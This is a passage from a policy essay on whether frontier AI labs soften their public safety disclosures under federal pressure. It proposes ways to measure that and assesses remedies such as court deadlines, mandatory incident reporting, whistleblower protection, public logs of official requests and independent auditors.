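In a good study, auditors would collect labs' internal test results, risk assessments and drafts of system cards, then match each serious finding to what the lab told the public. Readers who didn't know the lab or the date would rate the severity of both versions on the same scale. The difference between the two ratings would measure how much labs softened their warnings much better than a word count, since it wouldn't change merely because models had become safer or more dangerous.

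The auditors would then compare labs with more and less exposure to federal power, before and after each sanction. Exposure would depend on a lab's federal contracts, whether the federal review covers its models, and whether it had a release pending. Suppose the more exposed labs published 80% of their serious findings before the June order and 60% afterwards, while the less exposed labs went from 75% to 70%. If both groups' rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the order accounts for 15 points of the more exposed labs' 20-point drop.

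That assumption needs testing, since the more exposed labs are also the ones preparing share offerings. One test is to compare disclosure of findings about hacking, which officials have used to restrict models, with disclosure of findings about self-harm, which they have not. If both fell equally, fear of export controls would be a poor explanation. Another test is to compare the drafts a lab writes while a release is under review with those it writes after approval. Fear of officials should make the earlier drafts milder and the later ones franker, whereas pressure from a share offering should be much the same in both periods.

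Even this study would have weaknesses. The order against Anthropic probably worried its competitors too, and if they also became more cautious, the comparison would understate the effect. With only six labs and one sanction, the sanctioned lab has a one-in-six chance of showing the largest drop by luck alone, however many documents the study examines. The less exposed group would also be an awkward match, because it would have to include makers of open models and foreign labs such as France's Mistral, which received a failing grade in the July index.

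Most of the necessary data, including drafts and internal assessments, is private and held by the labs. The November audit of system cards recommended repeating its work with evaluators inside the companies or through an independent verification body. *Silent Revision* (2026) set out to measure undisclosed changes in labs' safety frameworks. Researchers could track published system cards in the same way, but they would still miss what a lab deleted before publication. Monthly figures would help the FT's analysis most, because they would show when Anthropic's rate fell.

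There is even less public evidence from the government's side. Researchers would need the unpublished review framework and a log of what officials asked each lab to do. In May, CAISI publicized new testing agreements with frontier labs, but even that web page was taken down a few days later. A source told Axios that staff were instructed to remove it and given no explanation (Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026)).

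Researchers could check labs' claims against federal test results, but they would first have to establish that the testers were free of political pressure themselves. According to an Associated Press story carried by PBS News in November (*AP sources*, 2026), staff at the center were reporting informally to a White House office.

### How strong the case is for each suspicion

The claim that labs now describe smaller dangers has little support. Anthropic raised a risk rating after the June order and OpenAI announced that a model had crossed its critical threshold, although both had reason to expect such news would interest officials. This is fairly strong evidence against a large, general weakening of labs' warnings. It doesn't rule out small deletions, or softer wording at labs that publish less, and Simula's findings show that a lab can play down a result in a card without hiding it.

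There is moderate evidence that labs avoid some public disagreement with the government. In interviews with Politico, people described a specific fear of pressing the White House, and AI employees predicted the same kind of caution in their brief in the Pentagon case. But the interviews concern lobbying at one tense moment, and OpenAI and Anthropic both openly criticized federal decisions that month. Nobody has yet identified a criticism that a lab prepared and then dropped out of fear.

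There is moderate evidence that labs change the framing of their risk statements to fit the administration's politics, but weak evidence that they change the facts. In the autumn of 2025, the emphasis of Amodei's statements changed soon after an official's attack, but Anthropic's findings and policies did not. A more recent example is ambiguous. In October 2026 Anthropic proposed a bill that included federal preemption of state AI laws, an idea the administration favors and the company had broadly opposed. The company may have meant this as a concession, but Curi reports that the bill irritated officials and that Anthropic's head of public affairs then walked back parts of it.

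## Rules that could separate safety disclosure from official favor

Under the disclosure inequality set out earlier, a lab stays silent when the sanction it fears outweighs what it gains by speaking. Rules can limit the sanction, make a warning less likely to trigger it, or make silence worse for the lab. Few governments have tried such rules on AI labs for long, so much of the evidence comes from older fields such as film censorship, aviation and pollution control.

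### Deadlines and prompt court review

Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theater manager, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censorship board. The state prosecuted him even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction because of the board's procedure. If the board rejected a film, the exhibitor had to sue and couldn't show it in the meantime. In one earlier case, the first court ruling had taken four months. The justices feared that exhibitors would give up, which would make the censor's decision final.

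Under *Freedman*, the censor has to go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. Until a judge rules, the censor can hold the film only for a short, fixed period, and the judge must rule promptly. Maryland rewrote its law to comply and kept its board until 1981, so the safeguards limited licensing but did not end it.

A similar rule for AI might let the Commerce Department hold a model for ten days and then require the department to persuade a judge. That would reduce the loss a lab risks by being frank. In the earlier example, if the loss fell from $2 billion to $200 million, the lab would stay silent only if disclosure raised the chance of a sanction by at least 25 percentage points, instead of 2.5. As in *Lakewood*, the judge would also need published criteria for checking the official's reasons.

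Labs probably can't get these safeguards from the Constitution alone. In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), the Supreme Court accepted ordinary court review for a city's licensing of adult businesses because the licensing criteria didn't depend on what the businesses sold. A judge could well treat a delayed AI model the same way, so Congress would have to write the deadlines into law.

Deadlines can also produce hasty approvals. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that medicines the Food and Drug Administration approved just before its deadlines had more safety problems later, though agency officials disputed the data. Federal AI testers could face the same pressure. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who said that labs recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if each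 review took 45 days, testers would have about three models to examine at any time.

### Reports that labs must make

When the law requires every large lab to report a result, officials can't treat the report as a provocation by one lab. Readers also know the result exists, so they can assume the worst if it is missing. The three main sets of rules differ in who receives the reports and how large the penalties are for violations.

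| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
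| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European code, published in July 2025, gives developers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether they sign or not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models around the time of release. They must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The public may see only a summary.

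The size of the fine matters. The disfavored lab in the earlier example expected a warning to cost it $100 million and bring in $50 million. A 10% chance of a $1 million fine adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of silence, too little to change the lab's decision. If the lab had $20 billion in revenue, a 10% chance of the maximum European fine would add $60 million, enough to make reporting the better choice. This calculation understates the effect of California's law, since most companies obey laws even when a violation would be cheap, and a proven violation would also damage a lab's reputation.

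Labs that must report risks to California or the EU would also find it harder to understate them to the federal government. The White House has asked labs to keep new models from British testers, who rely on voluntary agreements. If it asked them to withhold a report from the EU, a lab selling in Europe would have to break EU law to comply. But state officials have political preferences too. New York put its AI office in the department Maria Vullo ran when she allegedly pressed insurers to drop the NRA.

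The state laws are also vulnerable to federal action. The White House's December 2025 *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their reporting duties, labs would again be free to decide what to say about most dangers.

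Mandatory reports can also become boilerplate. American companies that sell shares to the public must describe their main risks, and many of these descriptions grew so long and generic that in 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission told companies to summarize any that ran over 15 pages. A lab could hide one bad result among pages of standard warnings. Regulators can make this harder by requiring specific contents, such as the tests a lab ran, the scores, the results for its previous model and the failures it couldn't fix. A required format will leave out dangers nobody anticipated, so labs would still need room to add their own warnings, and some protection when they do.

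### Protecting the report and the person who makes it

One proposal would bar officials from sanctioning a lab solely on the basis of its own safety report. They would first have to confirm the danger through their own tests or other evidence. Suppose officials who could act on a report alone would sanction the disfavored lab 5% of the time, but could confirm the danger in only 40% of those cases. The rule would then cut the chance of a sanction to 2% and the expected cost from $100 million to $40 million, which is low enough for the lab to publish.

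Aviation has a similar rule separating safety reports from punishment. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but many didn't trust the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which can't punish pilots, has collected the reports since 1976 and removes the names. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but accidents and crimes aren't protected. The program has collected more than a million reports.

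AI labs are harder to protect this way, because anonymity is useless when only one company makes the model. A strict bar on using a lab's report against it could also keep a dangerous model on the market while officials tried to confirm what its maker had already admitted. A short hold on the model during testing would reduce that danger. Officials can also nearly always find a second reason for a penalty. In the Pentagon case, a contract dispute was enough for one court to reject Anthropic's retaliation claim. The bar would work better if the government had to prove that it would have imposed the same penalty without the report.

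Whistleblower laws make concealment easier to discover. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to a manager, the state attorney general or a federal authority. It also requires large labs to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law doesn't specifically protect contractors, most other employees, or anyone who goes to the press. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would create federal protection for people who report AI security weaknesses or violations of law.

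These protections cover the employee's job but not the employer's product. An engineer who thinks officials will use a modest flaw to shut down the company's main model may still keep quiet, out of loyalty or because colleagues would lose their jobs.

### A public log of official requests

A rule could require officials to record each request they make to a lab about a model, with the date, the reason and the lab's answer, and to publish the record after a short delay. The record would show whether they had asked one lab to wait three weeks and its competitor three days. It would also provide the evidence of causation that the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lacked. Readers of a system card could check whether the lab was negotiating with officials when it wrote the card.

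In many FCC proceedings, anyone who lobbies commissioners in a private meeting must already file a summary within two business days. Since 2010, Google has published counts of governments' requests to remove content, but a company that publishes such figures voluntarily can stop when they become awkward.

Logs omit phone calls that nobody records, and the June 2026 dispute began with phone calls. Requiring officials and labs to file separately would help, because an entry that appeared in only one log would attract attention. A filing duty would also mean that the lab didn't have to decide whether to embarrass the officials reviewing its next model. Some entries would have to leave out technical details for security, but the date, the office and the length of a delay would rarely help an attacker.

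### Who receives the warnings

Several of these remedies depend on federal testers who can contradict both the lab and the White House. The Commerce Department's testing center, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is poorly placed to do that. According to a November Associated Press story, the White House asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions.

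The White House didn't answer the reporter's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his science advisers to report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

A White House official told The Information in October that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the center. Kratsios and Cairncross lead the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, so some of the testers would answer to the people who decide what to do with the results.

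Neither story describes an official changing or suppressing a test result. Some people quoted by the AP think closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and money, which it needs. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months, and the director before that served only days. But the center has stopped publishing its research, so if someone softened a finding, outsiders would have no earlier version to compare it with.

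Congress could give the center's director a fixed term, give the center its own budget, and require it to publish results on a schedule. Those protections would make interference more visible, though a president determined to remove the director might still succeed. Labs could also send the same test results to several recipients, such as a state office, a foreign institute and an independent auditor, so that no single official could suppress them.

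Leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test models before release, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modeled on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The White House would have less influence over such a body, but the companies it tested would have more.

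### The September accord and its auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, relies on auditors that the companies choose themselves (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely and allows that Congress or regulators might later make the accord's steps binding.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published some after meeting with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

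The auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the five dated commitments requires a company to publish the findings or give them to the government, so the company's managers and board may be the only people who read them. As noted earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI have already sought a say in what evaluators publish.

The accord has no announced penalty for a company that breaks its voluntary promise to hire an auditor. Duball describes the arrangement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and the AP noted that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the accord. But the officials in charge have other powers. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Clayton, the intelligence director, leads the task force behind the deadlines and that Treasury Secretary Scott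 Bessent is a member. One of the task force's vice chairs, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon memo against Anthropic. A lab might reasonably doubt that it could refuse to hire an auditor without consequences.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) suggests why it matters who picks the auditor. The experiment covered factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire their own pollution auditors. These auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers had auditors assigned by lottery, paid them from a central fund and sent others to recheck some readings. The assigned auditors reported far more truthfully, and their factories then cut pollution.

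AI audits involve more judgment than measuring smoke, and few firms are qualified to do them, so a lottery would draw from a small pool. Central payment and random rechecks would be easier to copy. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but notes that other questions remain unanswered. The most important of these for honest disclosure is whether anyone outside the company will read the audits.

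### Bills in Congress

By early December Congress had enacted none of the main proposals. The most detailed, a bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was at imminent risk.

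Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent on September 29, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Warner intends to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The bill would make it illegal not to report incidents, but the reports would go to the department that restricted Anthropic's models. Cruz said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that he wanted a role for "independent judges", which is close to what *Freedman* requires.

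Cruz has been working on a bill on catastrophic risk with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Those talks had stalled by late September, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. He also wants federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, so a deal could end the reports labs now make under state law. In September two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on a separate AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

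The Center for American Progress describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced by August, as early attempts to address the problems it sees. Its own proposal would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. OpenAI backs the Frontier Act, but that doesn't show the bill is good, since a leading lab may welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A legal power to shut down models would give labs another sanction to fear, and so wouldn't encourage candor, unless it came with limits like those in the Center's proposal and replaced the looser powers that officials use now.

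Several proposals deal with jawboning directly. In 2023 the House passed the Protecting Speech from Government Interference Act, which would have barred federal employees from using their positions to get lawful speech censored, but it didn't become law. In October 2025 Cruz announced plans for the JAWBONE Act, which would let people sue officials who pressure platforms to suppress speech. The White House (2026) itself asked Congress, in its proposed *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, to stop the government from coercing AI providers to change content for partisan reasons.

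A clear right to sue could help plaintiffs like the NRA, which lost because of qualified immunity. But these proposals mainly cover what platforms carry and what models output. A lab that cut a paragraph from a system card under pressure might not be covered, and even if it were, it would have to sue officials who control its next release.

### The case for keeping some discretion

Emergencies and classified evidence are good reasons to let officials act before they explain themselves, but only for a limited time. American surveillance law already deals with both. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply to a special court for one within seven days. The judges see the classified evidence in private.

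That court normally hears only the government's side and has approved the great majority of applications, so a version for AI would need a lawyer or technical expert with a security clearance to argue for the lab. Judges may also defer heavily to the government on security, as the appeals court in Washington did in the Anthropic case. Even so, officials who know they must defend an order within a week have a reason to gather evidence first, which they don't have when they can just phone the company.

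A harder objection is that formal licensing can also chill speech. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, points to China, where regulators turned a light registration rule for algorithms into a licensing requirement and withheld approval until models reflected "core socialist values". Loesel argues that an American official could start by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons and end by asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. The Cato Institute likewise expects a formal vetting agency to favor established companies and punish disfavored ones. The history of broadcast licensing supports both concerns, since Congress wrote the system into law and presidents still used it against critics.

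A law that covered only a few measurable dangers and barred officials from considering a model's opinions or its maker's criticism would still leave some room for abuse, but less than broadcasting's vague public interest standard does. Loesel would rather rely on voluntary testing by CAISSI. That was reasonable in May 2026, but it is less convincing now that the center has stopped publishing and may be reporting to the White House. Cato dislikes vetting but wants Congress to set narrow limits by statute.

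Having no process may leave even more to officials' whims. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who had warned of a rushed response in an emergency, also argued in May that without one, officials would still get access to models through private channels, on terms that changed from case to case. But a settled process protects a candid lab only if officials have to use it. At the time of the directive against Anthropic, the process created by the June order was voluntary, its details were unfinished, and it did not limit the Commerce Department's other powers.
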